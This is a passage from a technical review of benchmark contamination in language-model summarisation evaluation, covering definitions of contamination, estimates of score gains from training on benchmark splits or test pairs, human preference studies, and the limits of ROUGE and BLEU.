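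Li and Flanigan (2023) are stricter still in *Task Contamination*, calling an evaluation zero-shot only if the model has seen no examples of the task. They define "task contamination" as the presence of task training examples in the pretraining data, even if those examples come from outside the benchmark. They agree with Palavalli and colleagues that test inputs without answers do not count as contamination.

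Li and Flanigan tested 12 models released between 2020 and 2023 on 16 classification tasks and one task of turning questions into database queries. On classification datasets that the models could not have trained on, they rarely did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. This supports a strict definition of overlap for those models and tasks. It does not show that later models need to train on examples of a task to do well on it, and none of the tasks was summarisation.

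Their inspection of tuning data gave less consistent results. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, had eight examples of one sentiment task in its tuning data and beat LLaMA on that task by 14.6 points. It also beat LLaMA by 24.2 points on a task for which they found no examples. Either the search missed relevant examples, or some of the improvement had another cause.

Sainz and colleagues classify contamination by what the model was trained on. Guideline contamination involves the instructions given to the people who labelled the data, such as the rule that SAMSum summaries must be in the third person. Raw-text contamination involves the original text without labels, and annotation contamination involves the labels, which in summarisation are the reference summaries. If the annotations come from the training or validation split, Sainz and colleagues reject claims of zero-shot or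 few-shot performance but still accept comparisons with models developed on the same splits. For example, they do not accept GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, as a zero-shot result, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on part of the GSM8K training set.

Sainz and colleagues also judge contamination to be much less frequent in instruction tuning than in pretraining, because researchers have to document their tuning data to publish. They give Flan and P3 as examples. But documentation makes overlap easier to find and doesn't remove it. The benchmark training splits in Flan are annotation contamination by their own definition. Their judgement is more plausible for test splits, and only for developers who publish their mixtures. They also point to a less visible route, in which developers tune a model on the output of a closed model that may itself be contaminated.

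Another objection concerns the word "contamination" itself. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) prefer "training on the test task" for the use of knowledge about evaluation tasks in training. They do not regard it as malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models. Flan's developers, for example, trained openly on public training splits, but their models still have an advantage over models that were not trained this way.

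Other researchers count overlap as contamination only if it raises the score. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes benchmark contamination as a leak from the test set that inflates performance and so makes the benchmark less useful for ranking models or making decisions. Under this definition, an evaluator who finds a test pair in the training data must also show that it raised the score. Evaluators can rarely do that for a large model, because it would require training a second copy without the leak.

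The choice of definition matters a lot for CNN/DailyMail. Flan-T5's tuning apparently exposed it only to the training split, but its exposure through C4 is unknown. The test articles and their bullet points were on public web pages from April 2015, so C4 may contain some of them. The researchers who searched C4 for XSum's summaries did not search for CNN/DailyMail's.

| Definition | Is Flan-T5 contaminated on CNN/DailyMail? |
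|---|---|
| Palavalli and colleagues: information about a test output | Not by its tuning data; unknown for C4 |
| *FictionalQA*: a leak from the test set that inflates the score | Not by its tuning data; a leak through C4 would count only if it raised the score |
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues: training on the test task as a separate problem | No, but comparisons with other models need an adjustment |
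| Sainz and colleagues: annotations, judged by split | Yes for zero-shot claims; no for comparisons with models developed on the same splits |
| Exposure to the evaluation distribution | Yes, strongly |
| Li and Flanigan: any training examples of the task | Yes |

Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *How Much are LLMs Contaminated?*, found no clear consensus on how to classify contamination. Even if evaluators agreed on a set of categories, they might apply them differently. When Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders apply their scheme to published evaluation documents, agreement was low, with a median kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The coders disagreed mostly about when a category applied, rather than about what a document stated. Evaluators should therefore report the facts, such as "trained on the CNN/DailyMail training split", as well as any verdict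 of "contaminated" or "clean".

### Matching the overlap to the claim

The claim that a model "can summarise without training" is the easiest to defeat, because any summarisation examples in the training data are enough to do so, whichever dataset they come from. The claim probably holds for few instruction-tuned models, since summarising is a common request. A narrower claim is often more useful. For example, T0's Newsroom score can support a claim about performance on an unseen dataset, but not on an unseen task.

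When the claim is that one model beats another, the difference in their exposure matters most. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* argues that one model family may seem superior to another because it had more training on the test task. Two models tuned on the same Flan mixture have had the same training on CNN/DailyMail, so that training alone doesn't make their comparison unfair. It could make a comparison between Flan-T5 and the original GPT-3 unfair, because only Flan-T5 was tuned on that mixture.

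In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of some models' pretraining data. To check whether these models did worse on a multiple-choice biology test because they lacked the knowledge or because they had less practice with the format, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same 98,764 multiple-choice documents. The filtered model still did significantly worse, which makes lack of practice an unlikely explanation. The extra training helped little overall, which the researchers attributed to the Flan data the models had already seen.

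Equal exposure does less to make a comparison fair if both models have seen the test pairs. Palavalli and colleagues cite research showing that larger models memorise more, so the larger model could score higher by recalling more reference summaries.

Memorised test references do not help a model summarise new articles, so a benchmark score cannot support a claim that the model "will work on new articles" if there was exact-pair or altered-pair exposure. Article-only exposure weakens the support, because the model may have become familiar with the test articles. Training-split exposure is harmless if the new articles and the desired summaries resemble the benchmark's. For example, a BBC editor who wants opening sentences for BBC stories has good reason to use a model trained on XSum, but a hospital cannot assume that the same skill will carry over to summaries of patient records.

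A private test set of new BBC stories would keep the test references out of the training data, but Flan-T5 would still have been trained on the BBC's style. Angulo and colleagues also argue that private test sets in general solve only part of the problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds that researchers keep the methods that do well on a widely used benchmark, so over the years their methods can come to fit the benchmark even if no model trains on its test split.

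| Claim | Overlap that defeats it | Overlap that need not defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| "Can summarise without training" | Task exposure, training-split exposure, altered pairs or exact pairs | Article-only exposure |
| "Can summarise this dataset without having trained on it" | Training-split exposure, altered pairs or exact pairs | Task exposure, if the evaluator reports it |
| "Beats model B" | Task, training-split or article-only exposure that differs enough to explain the gap; altered or exact pairs in either model's data | Equal task or training-split exposure |
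| "Will work on new articles" | Altered pairs or exact pairs; also training-split exposure, if the new articles or desired summaries differ from the benchmark's | Task exposure; training-split exposure, if the new articles and desired summaries resemble the benchmark's |

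## Estimating the gain from having trained on a benchmark's training split

Training on XSum's training split normally raises a model's score on XSum's test articles, even if the model never saw those articles. To find out by how much, a researcher would tune the same model twice, once on a mixture that includes the benchmark and once on the same mixture without it:

gain on a benchmark = score after tuning with its training split − score after tuning without it

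Few evaluators can afford this for a large model, and only the developer can do it for a closed one. T0 allows a cheaper estimate because its training mixture included some news benchmarks but not Newsroom.

### T0 against GPT-3

Goyal and colleagues scored summaries that several models wrote of 500 test articles from each of CNN, DailyMail, XSum and Newsroom. PEGASUS, an older summariser, was fine-tuned separately on each benchmark. GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) had no known training on any of the four. They told GPT-3 to write three sentences for CNN and DailyMail articles, two for Newsroom and one for XSum, and gave T0 similar instructions. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores.

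| Test articles | Did T0 train on this benchmark? | PEGASUS | T0 | GPT-3 | T0 minus GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Yes | 28.23 | 28.46 | 24.71 | +3.75 |
| DailyMail | Yes | 36.65 | 33.95 | 28.08 | +5.87 |
| XSum | Yes | 39.63 | 35.84 | 20.60 | +15.24 |
| Newsroom | No | 35.68 | 21.41 | 22.18 | −0.77 |

T0's average lead on the three sets it had trained for is (3.75 + 5.87 + 15.24) ÷ 3, or 8.29 points. Newsroom gives an idea of how the two models compare when T0 lacks this advantage. Subtracting the Newsroom difference gives the estimate:

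8.29 − (−0.77) = 9.06

By this calculation, training on a benchmark's training split raised T0's scores by about 9 points on ROUGE-L, 9.4 on ROUGE-1 and 8.0 on ROUGE-2.

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. The subtraction cancels anything that helps one model equally on every benchmark, such as greater general ability. It should also cancel most of the benefit of T0's general summarisation training, since that training should help on Newsroom too. The 9 points therefore estimate the gain from training on the particular benchmark, beyond the gain from training on other summarisation datasets.

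The estimates vary widely, from 4.5 points for CNN and 6.6 for DailyMail to 16.0 for XSum. CNN and DailyMail are two halves of one benchmark, and counting them as one raises the average from 9.1 to 10.8. An evaluator judging an XSum score should use the XSum estimate, not the average.

All these figures are rough. T0 has 11 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, and the two were trained differently throughout. The subtraction removes the effect of these differences only if they matter equally on every benchmark. For CNN/DailyMail and XSum, Goyal and colleagues took T0's instructions from the templates used to train it, so some of T0's lead may come from familiar wording. GPT-3 may also have been trained on some of these benchmarks. If its training data included CNN/DailyMail or XSum, the true gain is larger than the estimate, and if they included Newsroom, it is smaller.

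The calculation also relies on a single untrained benchmark. The 95 per cent interval of 0.25 points that See and colleagues reported for 11,490 articles would widen to about 1.2 points for 500, so T0 and GPT-3 may actually perform equally well on Newsroom. If they do, the estimate would change by less than a point. A more serious problem is that Newsroom's reference summaries have no common style, so T0 might have gained little even from training on them.

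The PEGASUS scores make this last explanation unlikely. PEGASUS trained on Newsroom and beat GPT-3 there by 13.5 points, so Newsroom's references have features that a model can learn. PEGASUS also provides a second estimate of the gain. T0 trailed it by an average of 2.1 points on the three sets that both had trained on, and by 14.3 points on Newsroom, which only PEGASUS had trained on. The difference is 12.2 points, somewhat more than the estimate from GPT-3.

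### What readers preferred

If T0's higher scores reflected better summaries, readers should prefer its summaries. Goyal and colleagues tested this on their 100 new CNN and 100 new BBC articles, recruiting 60 people in the United States for the CNN articles and 60 in the United Kingdom for the BBC ones. Each person read five articles, and three people judged the summaries of each article. They picked the best and worst of the summaries by T0, GPT-3 and BRIO (in the version fine-tuned for that publisher's benchmark), with ties allowed. The researchers did not define quality, but asked which summaries they would like to see while browsing the web.

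| Model | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |

The percentages are shares of articles, decided by majority vote. Readers preferred GPT-3 by a wide margin on both sets, although its ROUGE scores were the lowest of the three models on CNN, DailyMail and XSum. GPT-3 also scored below published results for copying an article's first three sentences. Readers who disliked T0's CNN summaries mostly complained that they were short or contained irrelevant details, such as long quotations. Those who disliked BRIO's BBC summaries often mentioned misleading or incorrect information.

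Length seems to explain little of the preference for GPT-3. Its CNN summaries were about nine words longer than BRIO's, but the correlation between extra length and extra votes was only 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for BBC. Readers also disagreed a good deal. The three readers unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30 per cent of articles, and the runner-up (BRIO for CNN, T0 for BBC) got at least one vote for more than 60 per cent.

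The human judgements and ROUGE scores also cover different articles. The ROUGE scores come from the old test splits, where XSum's articles lack their opening sentences, while the new BBC articles were complete. The human study therefore can't show that T0 wrote worse summaries of the XSum test articles, but it does show that T0 was not the better summariser of ordinary BBC news, despite its 15-point lead on XSum.

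Readers making a single overall choice may also reward fluent writing even if it contains less information, as Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They had people rate summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, separately for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. The human-written references beat all five models on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but were less coherent than the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude. Although the five datasets did not include CNN/DailyMail or XSum, whose references are unusually poor, some of GPT-3's popularity in 2022 may have come from smoother prose.

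### How imitation raises ROUGE

T0 learned to imitate the benchmarks' references in ways that GPT-3 did not. The next table compares the summaries in the human study with the original references for CNN and XSum. A "new" word or word pair is one that doesn't occur in the article.

| Articles | Author of summary | Words per summary | New words | New word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Original references | 46 | 17% | 54% |
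| CNN | T0 | 40 | 16% | 45% |
| CNN | GPT-3 | 68 | 16% | 41% |
| BBC | Original references | 23 | 36% | 82% |
| BBC | T0 | 20 | 26% | 67% |
| BBC | GPT-3 | 28 | 16% | 42% |

The instructions specified only the number of sentences. GPT-3 followed them but otherwise wrote in the same way for both publishers, with 16 per cent new words for each. T0 used far more new words for BBC articles than for CNN ones, as the references do. Its sentences were also shorter than GPT-3's. On CNN articles they averaged 15 words, which is closer to the length of a CNN bullet point than GPT-3's average of 23.

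Length affects the score directly. For a summary of m words that shares s words with a reference of r words, the F1 formula simplifies to

F1 = 2s ÷ (m + r)

Suppose that a 40-word summary from T0 and a 68-word summary from GPT-3 each share 15 words with a 46-word CNN reference. T0's ROUGE-1 F1 is then 30/86, or 0.35, and GPT-3's is 30/114, or 0.26. In practice a longer summary usually shares more words with the reference, which is one reason the real gap on CNN was smaller (35.1 against 31.9).

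Stock phrases have a similar effect. GPT-3 often began its summaries with phrases like "The article is about". In the Harwick example, the summary "Harwick council is closing its only swimming pool in March" shares eight of its ten words with the ten-word reference, for an F1 of 0.80. "The article is about Harwick council closing its only swimming pool in March" shares the same eight words but is thirteen words long, so its F1 is 0.70. A model trained on XSum learns not to begin that way, and gains ten points on this article without summarising it any better.

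Models also learn from the training split what to include. The CNN version of BRIO favoured the beginning of the article and filled its summaries with names, dates and percentages, like the bullet points it had trained on. GPT-3 covered more of the article in less detail. A reader may find that more useful, but a summary that mentions points missing from the reference scores lower on precision.

The best evidence that these habits matter comes from an experiment that changed only the references. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models*, asked three news experts to write new reference summaries for 200 test articles from each of CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The experts had to include the main people or organisations, the date, the event and its result, if the article gave them. The researchers scored the same model summaries against both the old and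 the new references. The table gives ROUGE-L for PEGASUS, which had been trained on each benchmark, and for the version of GPT-3 that Goyal and colleagues used.

| Articles | References | PEGASUS | GPT-3 | PEGASUS minus GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Original | 36.86 | 27.51 | +9.35 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Experts' | 33.84 | 34.25 | −0.41 |
| XSum | Original | 29.30 | 15.86 | +13.44 |
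| XSum | Experts' | 17.03 | 25.42 | −8.39 |

Scoring the same summaries against rewritten references eliminated PEGASUS's lead on CNN/DailyMail and put it far behind on XSum. The difference between the models shifted by 9.8 points on CNN/DailyMail and 21.8 on XSum. BART and T5, which were also fine-tuned on the benchmarks, lost points too. The old and new references have almost the same average length (50 and 51 words for CNN/DailyMail, 22 and 23 for XSum), so the shift must come from wording and content.

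However, the experts' XSum summaries stay closer to the article's wording than the originals do. About 71 per cent of their word pairs don't appear in the article, compared with 88 per cent in the originals. This favours GPT-3, which also stays close to the article's wording. The experiment shows that ROUGE depends strongly on how well the model's style matches the references, but it can't establish that GPT-3 is 8 points better. PEGASUS also scored about ten points lower on the original XSum references than it did for Goyal and colleagues, so the size of the swing may depend on the set-up.

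### When a learned style counts as skill

One fair reply is that writing in a required style is part of a summariser's job, just as learning a newspaper's house style is a legitimate part of a new sub-editor's job.

The reply holds if the eventual user wants that style and the references are good examples of it. Goyal and colleagues accept this, and expect that a model fine-tuned on a large set of high-quality summaries might beat GPT-3 at writing similar ones. But they doubt that people want the style of the existing benchmarks. Research on news summarisation adopted bullet points because the data came from CNN's website, although nobody had shown that readers preferred them.

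The quality of the references is also doubtful. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowd workers rate the references and the output of 18 model set-ups on 100 articles from each of CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The workers judged whether each summary was faithful, with yes-or-no answers averaged to a score between 0 and 1, and rated its relevance from 1 to 5.

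| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail: faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail: relevance | XSum: faithfulness | XSum: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.84 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 3.00 |
| PEGASUS | 0.97 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 3.85 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 3.89 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no examples | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.28 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, five examples | 0.98 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.33 |

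Raters judged only 37 per cent of XSum's references faithful to the article. Each reference is the opening sentence of a BBC story, which is removed from the article and often contains facts that the rest of the story does not repeat. A model trained to write such sentences therefore learns to add facts that are not in the article. Including five XSum examples in the prompt lowered GPT-3's faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77 and raised its coherence from 4.41 to 4.83, slightly above BRIO's 4.68. Both changes made its summaries more like those of models trained on the benchmark. These separate ratings also support the readers' verdict on BRIO's BBC summaries, because fluency alone can't explain a gap in faithfulness.

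ROUGE-L is then a misleading measure of summary quality. On XSum, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27 between a model's ROUGE-L score and its faithfulness, so models with higher scores tended to be less faithful. They paid freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each benchmark, and the correlation on XSum became clearly positive when these summaries were used as references. ROUGE-L worked better on CNN/DailyMail, where its correlation with relevance was 0.72. Fine-tuned models still scored too high there, but among the large language models a lead of more than 5 points usually went with better human ratings. ROUGE differences are therefore more trustworthy between models that had the same exposure to the benchmark.

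The same study contains evidence that training on summarisation can bring real improvement. An instruction-tuned GPT-3 with 350 million parameters scored 4.02 for coherence on CNN/DailyMail, while the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored 2.65. The original often ignored the instruction and wrote irrelevant text. As far as researchers knew, OpenAI had not tuned such models on these benchmarks. The improvement may come partly from learning to follow instructions of any kind, partly from practice at summarising and partly from training on human preferences, none of which requires imitating CNN's bullet points.

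The reply works for a publisher who wants BBC-style introductions and checks their accuracy, but not if the score is meant to show that one model understands news articles better than another, especially if only one of them had a chance to learn the style.

### Flan-T5's scores on SAMSum

*Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models* (Manuvinakurike, Sahay and colleagues, 2023) tested models that could run on a personal computer. It used the validation splits of SAMSum and DialogSum, another collection of dialogues with summaries, and six instructions from the public template collection behind P3. On SAMSum, Flan-T5-XL scored 39 on ROUGE-L and Llama-7b-chat, a general chat model, scored 13.

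Flan-T5 had trained on SAMSum's training split, but the paper does not say so. The researchers describe Flan-T5 as tuned on 1,836 tasks without mentioning that SAMSum is among them, although the appendix to the Flan 2021 paper already listed it. In a footnote, they say that T0++ had been exposed to SAMSum and that they had too little information to rule out exposure for other models. A reader who saw only the results table would take the scores of 39 and 13 as a fair comparison between models that had not trained on SAMSum.

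DialogSum makes another difference calculation possible because it is not among the eleven summarisation datasets in Flan 2021. Flan 2022 also draws on other collections, which may contain DialogSum. If they do, the calculation would understate the gain. The researchers reported scores across the six instructions and for the instruction that worked best with each model.

| Model | SAMSum, six instructions | DialogSum, six instructions | SAMSum, best instruction | DialogSum, best instruction |
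|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 39 | 29 | 39 | 31 |
| Flan-T5-small | 33 | 17 | 33 | 20 |
| Llama-7b-chat | 13 | 15 | 24 | 21 |

Across the six instructions, Flan-T5-XL led Llama-7b-chat by 26 points on SAMSum and 14 on DialogSum, which suggests a gain of 12 points from training on SAMSum. With the best instruction for each model, the leads shrink to 15 and 10 points, and the estimated gain to 5. Llama's SAMSum score nearly doubled with a better instruction, while Flan-T5-XL's did not change. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from learning the expected kind of answer, which a careful prompt could also specify. Because the published scores are rounded, each estimate could be off by up to 2 points.

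Flan-T5-small is the most suspicious case. It has only about 80 million parameters, but it beat the 7-billion-parameter Llama by 20 points on SAMSum and by 2 on DialogSum. With the best instructions, it was still 9 points ahead on SAMSum but 1 point behind on DialogSum. A general ability to summarise conversations should have helped it on both benchmarks.

Length again explains part of the result. SAMSum's references are about 18 per cent as long as the chats, compared with 24 per cent for Flan-T5-XL's summaries and 32 per cent for Llama's. GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs were nearly twice as long as the chats, so its score of 10 probably reflects a problem with the prompt or the processing of its answers. That score is not good evidence that Flan-T5 summarises better than GPT-3.5.

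Manuvinakurike and colleagues also tuned some models further on transcripts of city council meetings. Flan-T5-XL gained only 1 point on SAMSum and 2 on DialogSum. These small gains are weak evidence that training on summarisation in another style helps little, because the reported learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, was 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is far below the usual range, and if the figure is correct, the tuning could hardly have changed the model.

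### The same model before and after tuning

Comparing a model with itself avoids the differences in size and pretraining that complicate the T0 estimate. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tune a model on summarisation data, but they add whole sets of data at once, so they do not isolate the effect of one benchmark in a larger mixture.

The smallest gain, about 2 ROUGE-L points, comes from GPT-2, an old model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning it on CNN/DailyMail raised its ROUGE-L score from 10.2 to 12.3 and its ROUGE-1 score from 13.7 to 18.6. The tuned model was still a very poor summariser, since copying the first three sentences of each article scores 40.3 on ROUGE-1. Its gain is therefore weak evidence of how much a stronger model would learn from the same data.

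Bae, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *HiVe*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six summarisation datasets, including CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Gigaword. The tuned model averaged 26.0 on ROUGE-L for those six and 17.6 for five others. This 8.4-point difference is close to the 9 points for T0 but does not estimate the same thing, because some datasets are harder to score well on than others. Within the six used for training, the averages ranged from 14.9 to 39.4. A proper estimate would subtract the untuned model's scores on the same eleven datasets.

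A much larger experiment supplies that baseline. In *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025) tuned 15 open models on 19,530 examples from eight datasets, including BBC news stories and a translated version of SAMSum. The examples covered six languages, and the summary was often in a different language from the document. They tested every model on 14,150 other examples from the same datasets, both before and after tuning. They also screened the test examples for signs that a model had already seen them, and kept the share of suspect examples below 1 per cent.

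All 15 models gained between 13.7 and 16.4 ROUGE-L points. Llama-2-13B rose from 13.0 to 29.4, far above the 16.6 that GPT-4o scored without tuning. The prompts already contained worked examples before tuning, so a few samples of the desired style were not enough to match the effect of tuning. Some of the gain is unrelated to the style of the references, because tuning also cut the share of summaries that Llama-2-13B wrote in the wrong language from about 9 per cent to 1 per cent.

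GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also rated the tuned models' summaries higher. For Llama-2-13B, conciseness changed by far the most, rising from 3.20 to 4.59 on a five-point scale. Coherence rose from 4.34 to 4.70 and relevance from 4.50 to 4.72. Since the judge did not score word overlap, tuning seems to have improved the summaries as well as their resemblance to the references. However, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated News Article Summarization* (2025) reports a lower average quality rating for GPT-4o mini with fine-tuning (9.2) than without it (9.8). The leading models' ratings in that paper were all so close to 10 that this difference is weak evidence against a gain from tuning.

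Human checks of 100 documents in the multilingual experiment showed that, after tuning, more summaries described events with no basis in the document, a problem that neither ROUGE nor GPT-4o's ratings had revealed. The share rose from 17 to 23 per cent for Llama-2-13B and from 12 to 17 per cent for Vicuna-13B, a related model. The researchers suspect that the human-written references contain background information from outside the documents, and that the models learned to add such information whether or not it was true.

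## Estimating the gain from having seen the test examples themselves

A model that has trained on XSum's test pairs should score higher on them, but memory would explain only part of the gain. The test pairs are also good examples of how to write an XSum summary, so they teach the same skill as pairs from the training split. To separate memory from practice, researchers need three copies of one model. One trains on the test pairs, one trains on the same number of other pairs from the same dataset, and one gets neither. The gain from having seen the test examples is

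gain from test pairs = score after training on the test pairs − score after training on as many other pairs

Subtracting the score of the copy that got neither would count ordinary practice as contamination.

### GPT-2 on three summarisation benchmarks

Palavalli and colleagues ran this experiment on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. From each dataset they took a training set, a test set and an "in-domain" control set, all of equal size. They first continued the model's pretraining on either the test set or the in-domain set, with 10,000 ordinary web documents added, and then fine-tuned it on the training set, as a developer would. Other versions skipped the extra pretraining, and one of these was fine-tuned directly on the test set. They trained each version three times, with the data in a different random order each time. The table gives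 average ROUGE-1 scores and standard deviations.

| Extra pretraining | Fine-tuning | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None (zero-shot) | 21.98 ± 0.26 | 12.52 ± 0.11 | 11.73 ± 0.14 |
| None | Training set | 27.22 ± 0.53 | 26.28 ± 0.48 | 32.95 ± 0.57 |
| In-domain set | Training set | 29.81 ± 0.48 | 26.43 ± 0.41 | 33.61 ± 0.46 |
| Test set | Training set | 29.84 ± 0.48 | 26.53 ± 0.51 | 34.34 ± 0.45 |
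| None | Test set | 33.60 ± 0.58 | 29.87 ± 0.41 | 36.36 ± 0.53 |

Subtracting one row from another separates the effects:

| Effect | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the training set | +5.24 | +13.76 | +21.22 |
| Seeing more pairs from the dataset beforehand | +2.59 | +0.15 | +0.66 |
| Seeing the test pairs instead of those extra pairs | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.73 |
| Fine-tuning on the test set instead of the training set | +6.38 | +3.59 | +3.41 |

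On XSum and SAMSum, nearly all the improvement over zero-shot came from ordinary fine-tuning. On CNN/DailyMail, extra in-domain pairs also helped, with a gain of about six standard errors. Including test pairs in the earlier training added almost nothing on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. On SAMSum it added 0.73, which is about two standard errors, since the standard error is √[(0.45² + 0.46²) ÷ 3], or 0.37. With only three runs of each version, that gain could well be chance.

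The last row is different, with gains of 3.4 to 6.4 points that are all at least seven standard errors. The training and test sets were the same size, so these gains don't come from a larger amount of data. A leak therefore matters most when the model trains on it last, which is a concern for instruction tuning because it comes near the end of training. A test pair in a Flan-style mixture is closer to the last row of the table, while a BBC page in C4 is closer to the row above it. But GPT-2 trained only on the test set in its final stage. In Flan 2021, where XSum supplies about 1.6 per cent of the examples, leaked pairs would be mixed with far more other data, which would probably weaken their effect.

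Palavalli and colleagues also altered the leaked test pairs in four ways, and made a control for each by altering the in-domain pairs in the same way. The next table gives the ROUGE-1 difference between each leak and its control.

| Form of the leak | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pairs | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.73 |
| Pairs scattered among web documents | +0.87 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
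| Summaries without their articles | −0.53 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| GPT-3.5's summaries instead of the references | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Summary placed before the article | +0.41 | +0.98 | +0.11 |

The fifteen differences average 0.23 points. The largest, 0.98 for XSum with the summary first, arises because the control scored low. The leaked version scored 26.27, almost the same as the 26.28 from fine-tuning alone, while its control scored 25.29. Ordinary web copies of BBC stories also put the summary first, so such copies do not seem to raise the XSum score, at least for this model.

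On CNN/DailyMail, the GPT-3.5 summaries raised the score to 31.3 with the test articles and to 31.2 with other articles, more than a point above the result with real references. They did not help on XSum. GPT-3.5's own summaries score well above the fine-tuned GPT-2 on CNN/DailyMail (38.7) but below it on XSum (24.2). Imitating GPT-3.5 therefore helps only where its style is close to that of the references.

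These results may not hold for a modern model. GPT-2 is small, and larger models memorise more. OpenAI never published GPT-2's pretraining data, which may already have contained some of the test articles, and this would shrink the measured gain. The leak also came at the very end of pretraining, which should exaggerate its effect compared with a leak at a random point. The gain also depends on the task. When Palavalli and colleagues repeated the experiment on question answering, several forms of leak raised scores above their controls more clearly. A question often has one correct answer to remember, whereas many different summaries of an article can get a good ROUGE score.

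### Leaks with no fine-tuning afterwards

In the earlier-leak condition, GPT-2 always trained on clean pairs after the leak, which may have hidden what it had memorised. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) left out that step in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*. They pretrained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, three times for each condition. Without a leak, it averaged 24.8 on ROUGE-1 for CNN/DailyMail. Adding the 11,490 test articles to the pretraining data raised this to 26.8, and adding their reference summaries as well raised it to 28.8.

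Adding the reference summaries to the leaked articles therefore raised the score by a further 2.0 points. This figure does not separate memory of the test pairs from practice at the task, because no copy of the model trained on an equal number of other CNN/DailyMail pairs. The leaked pairs also contained the test prompt, "TL;DR:", so the model could have learned to write a summary after it. The 2.1-point gain from the articles alone is less certain, since scores in the clean runs had a standard deviation of 1.3. If this gain is real, exposure to the articles alone can inflate a small model's score.

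Experiments on code summarisation, in which a model describes what a piece of code does, confirm that later fine-tuning can hide a leak. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) put test pairs into the pretraining data of a 150-million-parameter GPT-2. After fine-tuning on tens of thousands of clean examples, the model scored no better than an uncontaminated copy, but without fine-tuning its ROUGE-L score was 15 to 67 per cent higher.

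They also tested two larger models, LLaMA-33B and StarCoder, on code and descriptions from the models' published pretraining data. Retraining such models would have cost too much, so they compared the models' scores on the original examples with those on slightly altered versions. When a model had seen the code and its description together, it scored 6.5 to 18.4 per cent higher on the originals, as measured by ROUGE-L and BLEU, a similar measure used mainly for translation. Across the tasks they tried, seeing only the inputs, only the outputs, or both in separate places made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than that from the GPT-2 experiment, because altering an example may make it harder as well as new.

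### BLOOMZ and the FLORES translation benchmark

The closest parallel to test pairs in a summarisation mixture comes from translation. The instruction-tuning data for BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, included FLORES-200, a benchmark that gives the same sentences in some 200 languages. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 997 FLORES sentences in 15 languages to compare the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reported training on FLORES.

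BLOOMZ scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into eight of the languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. Llama reached 30 to 40 in only a few directions. The models differ, so the gap alone does not prove memorisation. But on two other test collections, BLOOMZ scored near zero when translating from English into Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. A model that could translate into those languages would not have scored so low.

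BLOOMZ had mainly memorised the target text, and could recall it from inputs quite different from the original source sentences. Tan and colleagues used Llama to paraphrase the Vietnamese sentences and, separately, to produce new Vietnamese versions by translating from Portuguese. The paraphrases were much closer in wording to the originals (62.6 BLEU against 30.8), yet BLOOMZ scored lower when translating them into Tamil (62.2 against 79.4). It even scored above 10 BLEU when translating into a few languages from Ewe and Maori, which it does not support.

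Names seem to be one trigger for recall. When the researchers replaced every name in the source sentences, BLOOMZ lost 10 to 20 points. Llama lost about 10, because a correct translation of a new name no longer matches the reference. Only the part of BLOOMZ's loss that exceeds Llama's therefore suggests memorisation. If summarisers behave the same way, a model could recall an XSum reference from a shortened or reworded article that keeps unusual names.

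To reproduce the effect, Tan and colleagues tuned Llama on FLORES pairs between English and ten other languages until it had memorised many of them. BLEU, which measures word overlap, then rose by up to 16 points even for language pairs that were not used in tuning. But scores on COMET, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, fell for almost every pair. The researchers suspect that Llama reproduced some sentences perfectly from memory and translated the rest worse. An evaluator using only BLEU would have concluded that tuning had improved the translations.

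### Model size and repetition

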